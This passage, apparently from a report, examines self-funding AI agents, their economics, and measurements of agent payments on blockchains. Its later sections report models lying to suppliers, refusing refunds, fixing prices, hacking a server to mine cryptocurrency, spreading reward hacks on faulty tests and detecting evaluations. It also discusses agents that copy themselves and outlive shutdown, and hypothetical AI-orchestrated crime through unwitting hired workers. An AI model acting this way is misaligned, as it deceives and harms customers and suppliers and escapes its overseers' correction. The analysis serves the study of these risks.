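People helped with the robot's first sales. Robonomics (2021), the project that connected the arm to Ethereum, announced auctions from 23 to 30 March 2021. Buyers bid for NFTs, blockchain tokens that each stand for a particular item, while the physical works went on display in a museum at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg. About a week into the sale, ITMO News reported bids of $800 to $1,600 for four pictures. Selling all four at those prices would have earned the robot between $3,200 and $6,400, but these were early bids, not final prices.

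At that stage the robot needed more help than the later paper suggests. According to ITMO News, its creators helped make the tokens, and the robot copied images that people gave it. A module that would let it generate its own pictures was still in development. The team may well have automated these steps later in the experiment.

Gaka-chu shows that a robot's earnings can pay for its materials without a person placing each order, but it is weaker evidence that a robot can support itself. Each drawing took about 15 minutes, so production speed did not limit sales, yet the robot sold only four works in half a year. The first buyers were bidding on a novelty during an NFT boom. A full account would also have to include the wages of the engineers, who had been working on the system since 2017.

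### Conway's Automaton

Software can cover its costs more easily because it needs no brushes or tyres. In February 2026 the programmer Sigil Wen released the Automaton, an open-source program that anyone can download and run. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own description, presents it as the first AI that can pay its own way, copy itself and improve itself without human involvement.

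When a user starts the program, it creates a wallet and begins to follow an initial instruction from that user, its "creator". It rents servers and AI models from Conway Cloud, a service that accepts stablecoins and does not ask customers to open an account. Before each step the program reads its balance, which determines how it behaves:

- At a normal balance, it uses the most capable models and checks for work often.
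- When money runs low, it changes to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops tasks that are not essential.
- At a critical balance, it keeps model use to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue.
- At zero, it stops.

A taxi has less room to economise in this way, because it needs good brakes however little money it has.

The Automaton can also rewrite its own code while it runs. It logs each change, keeps earlier versions and limits how often it makes changes, and it cannot alter a few files that contain its basic rules. A successful copy can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a "child" there. Christopher (2026) observes in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that none of the components was new. Wen added the rule that connects them, which is that the agent must earn enough to cover its costs or stop.

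So far this describes the program's design. There is much less evidence that it earns anything. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch, but an agent can be registered without earning any revenue. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of agents were running and upgrading themselves. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. This is good evidence of demand for free computing, but it also means that Wen was paying at least part of the agents' costs, so they were not fully self-funding.

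Wen would not say which strategies made money. He argued that an agent with a profitable method would keep it secret, as a human trader would. He expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well. He may be right, but outsiders still have no profitable agent to examine. Christopher wrote a few days after the launch that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at a meaningful scale.

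The most specific result on record is a loss, reported by a user who ran such an agent for 14 days and relayed by vmxd in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on inference and earned nothing. Inference cost about $2.80 a day, so even a very small income would have covered it. The post does not name the software, but the pitch it describes matches the Automaton's almost word for word.

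The agent had spent the two weeks writing many batches of proposals, drafting messages and compiling lists of prospects, but it had no customers. vmxd had read the code and thought it well made, and blamed the result on the lack of customers, reputation and a product, which a wallet does not provide. This is one run, reported second-hand, and other users may have done better. Still, the explanation fits the break-even condition, since the program had good control over its costs and almost none over R.

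A second account, *Surviving as an AI Agent*, is a post signed by an agent called Tiphis. It describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, with about $7.61 in credits remaining. The agent had started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped, some because they had too little money for their tasks. The post recommends cheaper models, which it says cut inference costs by about 90%, and lists four "revenue models that actually work", beginning with writing articles for tips. It gives no revenue figure for any of them and no starting balance, so a reader cannot tell whether the $7.61 was earned or left over. The post ends with a wallet address and a request for tips.

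The Automaton is meant to stop when its balance reaches zero, but its creator can keep it running by adding money. Its instructions include a command for this, with $5 as the example. An agent that has run for a year may therefore have survived on its own earnings or on its creator's money, and only its payment history would show which.

### Spore.fun and income from tokens

In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, agents sell tokens to raise money despite the shortage of customers. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) attributes the experiment to Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a company that provides sealed hardware for blockchain projects. Each agent has a wallet and a social-media account and issues its own cryptocurrency. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that the agents pay for their operation through these token launches and breed successors.

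When an agent reproduces, people who hold its token vote on proposals that set the child's character and purpose. The child inherits parts of the parent's configuration with some changes, and *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes this mutation and selection as deliberate features of the design. The agents run in sealed hardware with little direct human intervention, but they depend heavily on human attention online.

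An agent "dies" when the total value of its tokens falls below a set level, and whatever remains in its wallet goes back to the parent. This test differs from the break-even condition, because an agent that covers its server bill every week could still be eliminated if traders lose interest in its token, while one that steadily loses money could survive as long as its token is popular.

A token sale can pay for servers, but the buyers are mostly hoping that the price will rise, and they may not want anything the agent makes. Qu and colleagues similarly criticize most agents of this kind for relying on a single source of income, usually the launch of a joke cryptocurrency, which a change in one platform's rules could end. A token's price can also rise whether or not the agents make a profit. For example, fans launched a token named after the Automaton project, and MEXC reported that the token's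 total market value briefly exceeded $11 million before falling sharply.

In a paper that is partly design fiction, Hu and Fangting also point out that real blockchain software only freezes when it runs out of money. Anyone can revive it by sending more, even decades later. A stranded taxi's battery and tyres, however, would degrade while it waited.

### Shops and freelance work

Tests of AI models in ordinary business are closer to the taxi's situation, because the customers want goods or finished work. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began one such test, Project Vend, in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. A Claude model ran a small shop for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The steepest loss came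 from metal cubes, which the model bought at customers' request and sold for less than they cost.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a second phase had gone much better. The company used newer models, gave them better records of stock and costs, and made them check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Weekly losses became rare. Much of the improvement came from ordinary business procedure, which a taxi's software could copy. But people still moved the goods, and a self-funding shop would have to pay them and buy its own computing out of its sales.

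Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026, though Claude promised at least one customer a refund that it never paid. Both models have since had stronger successors. The results show that models can run a profitable business for a simulated year, although simulated customers turn up even if the business has no reputation.

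An agent can do freelance work without holding any stock. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design, and measures how often the result would satisfy a client. Qu and colleagues cite a top score of 2.5%, from late 2025. That score is a historical baseline for models now more than a year out of date, and current models may be able to earn more. The index also measures completed work rather than profit. An agent could complete a project and still spend more on model calls than the client paid.

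Qu and colleagues regard this lack of tests that count both revenue and costs as one of the main gaps in the evidence. Their example of a successful earner illustrates the problem. The agent's developer, Luis Benavides, reported that it had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. The agent would have made about $40 if each post cost eight cents to write and publish, but lost about $40 if each cost twelve.

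## How much of today's machine payment is independent trade

Single experiments such as Gaka-chu cannot show how many machines trade for themselves. Payment records look more promising, because anyone can count the x402 payments that settle on a public blockchain. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports about 138.5 million such payments on Base by the end of September 2026 and presents them as a sign of rapid growth in payments by AI agents.

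The number of payments does not show how much of the activity is independent trade. For each payment, the ledger records two addresses, an amount and a time. It does not show whether different people control the two addresses, or whether an AI model, a simple script or a person decided to pay. An operator with two wallets can send the same cent back and forth a million times, and the ledger will show a million payments. This costs the operator almost nothing when the facilitator pays the network fees, and it can raise a service's ranking in public indexes such as x402scan, which rank services by their number of completed transactions.

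### Does the money leave the payer's cluster?

Ling and colleagues examined every x402 settlement (completed payment) they could identify on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million, from 491,587 paying addresses.

The usual signs of fake trading are little help with this kind of payment. Identical amounts, constant activity and a shared source of funds look suspicious among human traders, but they are normal for software that buys data at a fixed price. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets:

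1. They traced where the paying wallets got their money. Wallets belong to one cluster if they share a funder that supplied almost nobody else, or if their addresses share a pattern too unlikely to be chance. Exchanges do not count as a shared funder, because they serve many unrelated customers.
2. They checked where the recipients sent the money afterwards.
3. They put each settlement into one of three categories.

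| Category | What the ledger shows | Share of settlements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient has no traceable link to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious settlements came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of one another. The largest internal cluster belonged to a payment service called lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and these wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the funder, so the net cost was $6,917. Ling and colleagues make no claim about the operator's intentions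 or business outside the blockchain.

Free settlement seems to have encouraged this activity. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee per settlement on 1 January 2026, daily settlements fell by about 684,000. Some large operators were winding down around the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure is everything the ledger does not prove fictitious. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached services advertised in Coinbase's public catalogue.

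The upper figure is generous because it includes all internal payments. Some of those may reflect real business, since companies that keep wallets for their customers' agents usually fund them centrally. To test how much their result depends on shared funding, Ling and colleagues treated every cluster with no other evidence linking it as possibly independent. The fictitious and internal share of settlements then fell from 84.98% to 72.38%.

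The lower figure is also uncertain. It could be too low because the catalogue omits private services, or too high because one person can fund two wallets through an exchange and leave no link between them. The ledger also doesn't show whether the seller in any of these payments delivered anything, or whether an AI agent chose to buy it.

Ling and colleagues scored how strongly each regular payer's activity rose and fell over the day, with zero meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.08 for fictitious payers, 0.12 for internal payers and 0.79 for payers of advertised services. The customers most likely to be real therefore seem to follow a human day, as they would if people were giving their software tasks. This does not rule out self-funding agents, because their activity could also follow human demand. For example, an ownerless taxi would be busiest when its passengers were awake.

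### Why the totals differ

Jin and colleagues counted 11,641,544 settlements on Base in the 30 days to 3 August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or an average of about five and a half cents each. The payments went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, which Jin and colleagues interpret as an active market with a broad base of sellers.

Jin and colleagues' method confirms that each payment took place, but it does not remove payments between one operator's own wallets. The "sellers" are addresses, and a single business can have thousands. One operator may also account for much of the total. Ling and colleagues found that on 9 June one payer began paying one recipient so often that settlements rose by about 395,000 a day. Jin and colleagues' average for all of Base was 388,051 a day, so if that pair was still active in July, it could account for most of their count.

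The broadest total comes from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, whose *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) reports 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025. Much of the gap between this and the $44.1 million that Ling and colleagues found on Base is due to the extra blockchains. Their rougher count for Solana was 49.5 million settlements worth $9.0 million, and adding it to their Base figures gives about 186 million settlements worth $53 million.

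Other published totals are further apart. According to ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold*, Bloomberg reported that automated systems made $24 million of transactions between 5 February and 7 March 2026. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, found $3 million on the blockchain for the same 30 days. Removing wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves, reduced that to $1.6 million. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an "adjusted" total of $15.0 million since May 2025.

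| Source | Period | Settlements | Value before screening | Value after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues (Base) | 280 days to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
| Hodge (three blockchains) | From May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Jin and colleagues (Base) | 30 days to 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | No screening |
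| Levine | 5 February to 7 March 2026 | Not given | $3 million | $1.6 million |
| Visa | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | Not given | $15.0 million |

Besides the period and the choice of blockchains, the totals depend on what counts as an x402 payment, since the ledger does not label them. On Base, Ling and colleagues' total would be $42.3 billion if they counted every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed a signed authorisation. It falls to $772 million if only the transfers that used such an authorisation count, and to $44.1 million if only those relayed by known x402 facilitators do.

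The screened figures agree more closely than the totals. Ling and colleagues, Hodge and Levine used different screens, and each removed roughly half of the value. About half of the money was therefore probably not ordinary commerce, and the other half may not have been either.

Hodge then estimated how much of the remaining $25.6 million came from AI agents. The share was 7.5%, or about $1.9 million, under a permissive test that counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. It was 0.6%, or about $154,000, under a strict test that also required payers to keep this up for months and either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would miss an agent that keeps buying one thing at one price, and could count an ordinary script that makes varied payments.

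Few sellers could support themselves on this trade. Ling and colleagues traced 25,163 advertised services on Base to 811 receiving addresses. Only 624 of those addresses had ever received a payment, and the median lifetime revenue among them was $3.96. The agent that earned nothing in its 14-day run spent about $2.80 a day on inference, so $3.96 would have paid for about a day and a half.

### Registered agents and their ratings

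Registers of agents might seem a better guide than payments to how much trade is independent. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registers where agents can list their services and customers can rate the agents. A charging station could use one to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar taxi.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied 173,473 registrations on three blockchains, from the system's launch in January 2026 to 13 May. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. These figures may overstate how many agents offer a working service, because an agent can list one that does not work. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a description, and 1% of owners' wallets held 58.5% of the agents.

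The ratings are even less reliable. An agent's owner cannot rate it from the registered address but can do so from a new wallet, and reviewers do not have to prove that they have dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when their wallets traced back to the same first funder, which was true of 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared funder doesn't prove coordination, because strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange may also have one. There is stronger evidence for the largest groups, which rated many agents in turn with the same scores and labels. Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base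 would have no rating.

A plain average of the ratings is also easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The register accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. A limit of 100 per rating would not help much, because the typical agent needs only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. On Base, that costs about a quarter of a cent. The standard itself warns against using unfiltered averages and leaves the filtering to outside services, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems it relies on did not yet exist.

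### Investment agents

Agents that invest money have attracted far larger sums than x402. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, began with more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and chose ten investment agents to study closely. Only three actively traded pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies, such as moving deposits to earn interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Yu and colleagues picked the ten to cover different types, so the result does not show what share of all such agents trade.

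Even for the projects with public wallets, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had started each trade. The developers they interviewed claimed little autonomy for their agents. The team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which people had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, said most were basic connections to other services. AI models have improved greatly since then, but a wallet's history still doesn't show who decides on its trades.

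Yu and colleagues also measured how buyers of the agents' tokens fared, using 925,323 wallets across 11 Solana projects, a group that partly overlaps with the ten. By the end of February 2026, the holders had lost a combined $191.7 million, while the projects' own funds were $34.3 million ahead on paper. In each project, the median holder made nothing or lost money. The top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of the gains.

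One project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for about $166 million of the total loss (its average loss multiplied by its number of holders), although it had only about 1% of the wallets. The total may also include losses on tokens that holders never paid for, because the method treats tokens received as a gift or transfer as if they had been bought at that day's price. The small losses of typical holders are harder to attribute to these problems, and they fit a market in which most buyers arrived late.

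These losses came mainly from falling token prices, not from the agents' trades. The tokens of an agent called Axelrod were worth a total of $22.7 million at their peak, but the agent never managed more than $2,244.

### Physical machines

None of these studies measures payments by physical machines. The merchants Hodge could identify sold AI services, financial services, data or speculative tokens, and no category covered charging, repairs or parking.

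The methods would also have trouble recognising a taxi. The account taxi pays through a bank, so its payments would not appear on the ledger. The wallet taxi and the ownerless taxi would leave the same kind of entry, because the ledger does not record ownership. A taxi that bought €20 of electricity at a time would fail Hodge's permissive test, which requires an average payment below one dollar. If a company's taxis paid the company's own charging station, Ling and colleagues' method could class the payments as internal, even though the taxis had received real electricity in return.

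Physical purchases leave evidence outside the blockchain. If a driverless taxi pays to charge its battery, for example, a researcher could match the payment to the charging station's meter and the car's battery log to show that the seller delivered electricity. The ledger alone cannot show this. To find out whether the taxi was self-funding, the researcher would also need its full accounts, including any money its owner had added.

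## How the need to earn can change a machine's behaviour

When the taxi's fares fall from €180 to €144 a day, it loses €21 a day. The quickest way to remove the loss is to stop paying for repairs. That cuts its daily costs from €165 to €130, so it gains €14 a day. After a month it has saved €1,050 on repairs, and its accounts look better than those of a taxi that replaced its brake pads on time.

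The taxi could stop paying into its replacement fund without endangering anyone. But if its daily fares fell by a third, to €120, it would still lose €5 a day after that cut, and it would have few other bills left to reduce. It needs electricity to run, the law requires insurance, and passengers notice dirty seats at once. It could, however, delay replacing worn brake pads, which passengers don't notice and which may keep working for weeks.

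A rule that the software must stop at a zero balance makes skipping the repair more attractive. Normally, the taxi's surplus of €15 a day adds up to about €27,000 over five years, which is a good reason to avoid a crash. If the wallet will be empty by Friday, there is no later income to protect, a fine does little to deter, and skipping the repair may be the only way to keep the taxi running. Christopher points out that the Automaton, which works under such a rule, is designed to survive rather than to complete tasks. The same article reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to "agents that lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". When that loop is long, months may pass before a person discovers a skipped repair.

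The owners of human-run firms near bankruptcy face the same temptation. If a risky cost cut works, they keep their company, and if it fails, creditors and injured customers bear much of the loss. Economists call this kind of last bet "gambling for resurrection". But people inside a firm can resist it. A driver may refuse to take out a car with bad brakes, a mechanic may report it, and a manager may worry about going to prison. The taxi has no driver to refuse, and the ownerless taxi has no owner who could add money in a bad month.

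Software can follow a strict rule every time, which a worried manager may not. The taxi could be programmed to stop taking passengers once a brake check is overdue, and a smart contract could reserve €35 of each day's fares for approved garages. The taxi would then run out of money sooner, but its brakes would still work when it did.

The danger of skipped repairs is so far only an argument, but there is some evidence from simulation that losses change an agent's behaviour. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of businesses in a simulated supply chain, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them. The ways to recover losses were often harmful, and included activities on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet with many illegal markets.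 Another phase tested whether agents would complete a purchase when the web page obscured its illegal context. The experiments show what agents may do when a harmful option is within reach, but not how often a real agent would look for one.

### Lying to suppliers and customers

There is much more evidence on deception, nearly all of it from simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how three new models each ran the simulated business in Vending-Bench 2 six times. All three lied to suppliers. The testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

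In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. It had asked for that discount but not received it. The competitor matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes.

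Customers fared badly too. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5, an earlier Claude model, paid only $8.54 in refunds across six games. A taxi could similarly save money by inventing a quote from a rival garage or refusing to refund a passenger whose ride it had cut short.

### Fixing prices

In another version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. The Ukrainian article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in July between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus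 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it. When Opus then matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the "management" to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

The management was an email address that acknowledged every report, said it might or might not act, and never intervened. The game therefore shows how models behave when nobody enforces the rules. An ownerless taxi would be in a similar situation, but a company with a competition lawyer would not.

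TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 proposed price floors and a division of products even after recognising that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* had reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

Developers can point to Opus 5.5, the next Claude model, as evidence that training changes this behaviour. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, however, so training against one kind of misconduct may not remove another. Qu and colleagues expect alignment training, which teaches a model to respect legal and ethical limits, to make crime less likely but not to rule it out over a long deployment.

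An agent that can choose its own model poses another difficulty. The balances in the table come from the solo version of the test, and the price-fixing results come from the version played against rivals.

| Model | Average balance after a simulated year | Dealings with suppliers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied | None |
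| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied | Proposed or joined in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied | Rejected about thirty times |

If the taxi tested models the way Hearn's car would test code, and kept whichever earned most, it would choose the one that fixed prices from the two Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in an earlier Claude model, which colluded less than its predecessors and also earned less. But the model that earned most in the table is also the only one that never lied, so honesty does not have to reduce earnings.

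Fees narrow Astra's lead to about $380, because a simulated year costs $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol. That lead is well within the margin of $1,074 that Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives for Astra's average. A taxi that chose between the models only on net earnings could easily pick the one that lies.

### From simulated shops to real ones

Some models notice that they are in a simulation, where nobody loses real money. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that it was in a test and recalled details of the paper about that test. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. A model that doubts whether its customers exist might lie to them more readily, or it might behave better because it expects to be graded. Simulations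 could therefore overstate or understate how badly models would behave with real customers.

Real AI-run shops have mostly been too easy to persuade rather than too ruthless. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model's instructions said that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, but the 2025 model still sold metal cubes to customers at a loss. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls another AI-run vending machine, which went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. Being this easy to persuade would also be a problem for a taxi with its own wallet. These cases are weaker evidence about current models, which bargain much harder.

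Andon Labs could document the lies in its simulations because it had the models' written reasoning, private notes and emails. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines, with more than 500 users, that the company monitored for deception, scams and attempts to gain power. Investigators rarely get such a full record of a human manager's decisions. A law-abiding taxi could therefore be more transparent than a human firm, for example by publishing every quote it received and every repair it postponed. But somebody has to require this, because an ownerless taxi that runs in sealed hardware can also keep its records secret.

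### Drifting into illegal income

The cheating in the vending machine simulations took place within an otherwise legal business, but Qu and colleagues argue that a self-funding agent might also change its line of business. An agent that adapts to whatever earns the most may find that spam or phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or bank details) pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. Unlike traditional malicious software, which usually sticks to one purpose, an agent could keep refining its methods based on the results.

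Hu and Fangting consider an agent whose owner has died. The software keeps running, but nobody checks it for changes or corrects them, and the market still rewards whatever behaviour covers its costs. They call such agents feral, after domesticated animals that live outside human control. Their real-world example is Spore.fun, where agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used and their descendants came to behave differently from one another. None of that behaviour is a crime, and the rest of their account is deliberately speculative.

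Krook (2026) reports in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, although its task did not call for this. The incident is evidence that an AI system can turn to illegal ways of making money without being told to. But the agent did not have to cover its own costs, so the incident is not evidence that a need to earn makes this more likely.

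Most agents do not earn enough to keep running for long, which limits the danger for now. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models generate ideas for real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026 had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. Agents like these would shut down within weeks without outside funding.

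The expectation that most self-funding agents will run out of money is only partly reassuring. An agent that is losing money has the most to gain from a dishonest shortcut, and it can do harm before its money runs out. If illegal work also pays better, the few agents that survive may be dishonest ones.

### Hiring people who do not know the plan

A program without a body can pay people to act for it. Krook's "AI criminal mastermind" is an agent that plans a crime, divides it into small jobs and hires people to do them through online labour platforms. Each job looks harmless, and no worker has to know what the others are doing.

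Suppose the taxi has skipped its repairs and now needs to pass a safety check that accepts photographs. It could pay one person to photograph the good tyres on another car and a second person to upload the pictures with a form. Neither person would know the taxi was deceiving the inspector.

Criminal law has long dealt with people who use others in this way. Krook cites *Saunders & Archer*, an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. The law treats someone in the wife's position as an "innocent agent", a person who carries out a criminal act without knowing it, and holds the planner responsible.

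This rule fails if the planner is software, which cannot have criminal intent in law. Krook gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise its meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may not have known about it, so possibly nobody is guilty.

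Krook would close the gap by making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a court could convict them without proof of intent. Developers would also be liable for harm to the public. But an ownerless taxi has no user, so more of the liability would fall on its developer, if anyone can identify one, and on hired workers, who can hardly investigate an unknown client when they are paid a few euros to photograph tyres.

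The AI criminal mastermind is hypothetical, but agents can already hire people. Krook describes listings on RentAHuman that asked people to take a photograph, attend a meeting or assess the quality of a school in Haiti. An agent posted one listing for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its user, David, at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Krook calls the site opaque and notes that some users consider it a scam, so the listings are better evidence that agents can advertise jobs than that they have become important employers.

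### Copies, and cheating that spreads

An agent that earns more than it costs has a financial reason to run more copies of itself. If one copy makes a profit of €5 a day, ten might make €50, until they start competing for the same customers. For taxis, the equivalent would be many cars running the same software. The copies would share the original's behaviour, so if it had found a profitable way to cheat, they would cheat too. They might also keep working after someone shut down the original. These risks are still mostly theoretical. The agents on Spore.fun do breed successors, but the 371 "children" that Tiphis described had all stopped.

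Bad habits can also pass between agents that are not copies of one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions were not to trick the tests and to report any task the agents could not complete honestly. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

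When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already recorded as accepted.

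The habit could carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating does not always last.

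The 94% figure comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which also accounted for about four-fifths of all the agents. Other models were less easily influenced, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it lied to suppliers in the vending test, so a model that behaves well in one kind of work may not in another. Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

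The agents were not earning money, so the study does not test the effect of financial pressure. It does suggest how a shortcut could spread once one machine had found it. If taxis shared their repair records, a record showing that a car skipped its brake check and still passed inspection would be like an accepted cheat in the study. Withdrawing the car's certificate later might not stop other taxis from copying it. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

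The agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour. This also limits how much a taxi could prove about its honesty by publishing its reasoning.

### Freelancers and employees

A self-funding agent can harm people without breaking any law. Qu and colleagues expect such agents to push down wages for online work that clients can divide into standard tasks. Agents work around the clock and cost little to copy. Qu and colleagues think junior and mid-level freelance programmers are most exposed, because much of their work comes in separate pieces that a client can check objectively. Wages for designing large systems and coordinating people should take longer to fall. Clients would benefit from faster work.

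An agent that spends $2.80 a day on inference can undercut freelancers by accepting a price that no human could live on, provided that its work is good enough and it can find a client. This argument is based on costs, not wage data, and it applies to any cheap AI, whoever owns it. A self-funding agent has to charge enough to cover its costs, while a company with investors can sell below cost for years. Freelancers therefore probably have more to fear from subsidised AI services than from self-funding agents.

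Agents may also become employers. Qu and colleagues object on ethical grounds that people would be working to keep a machine running and help it grow, when AI was meant to serve people. An AI already manages human staff at a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs set up. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but had forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder.

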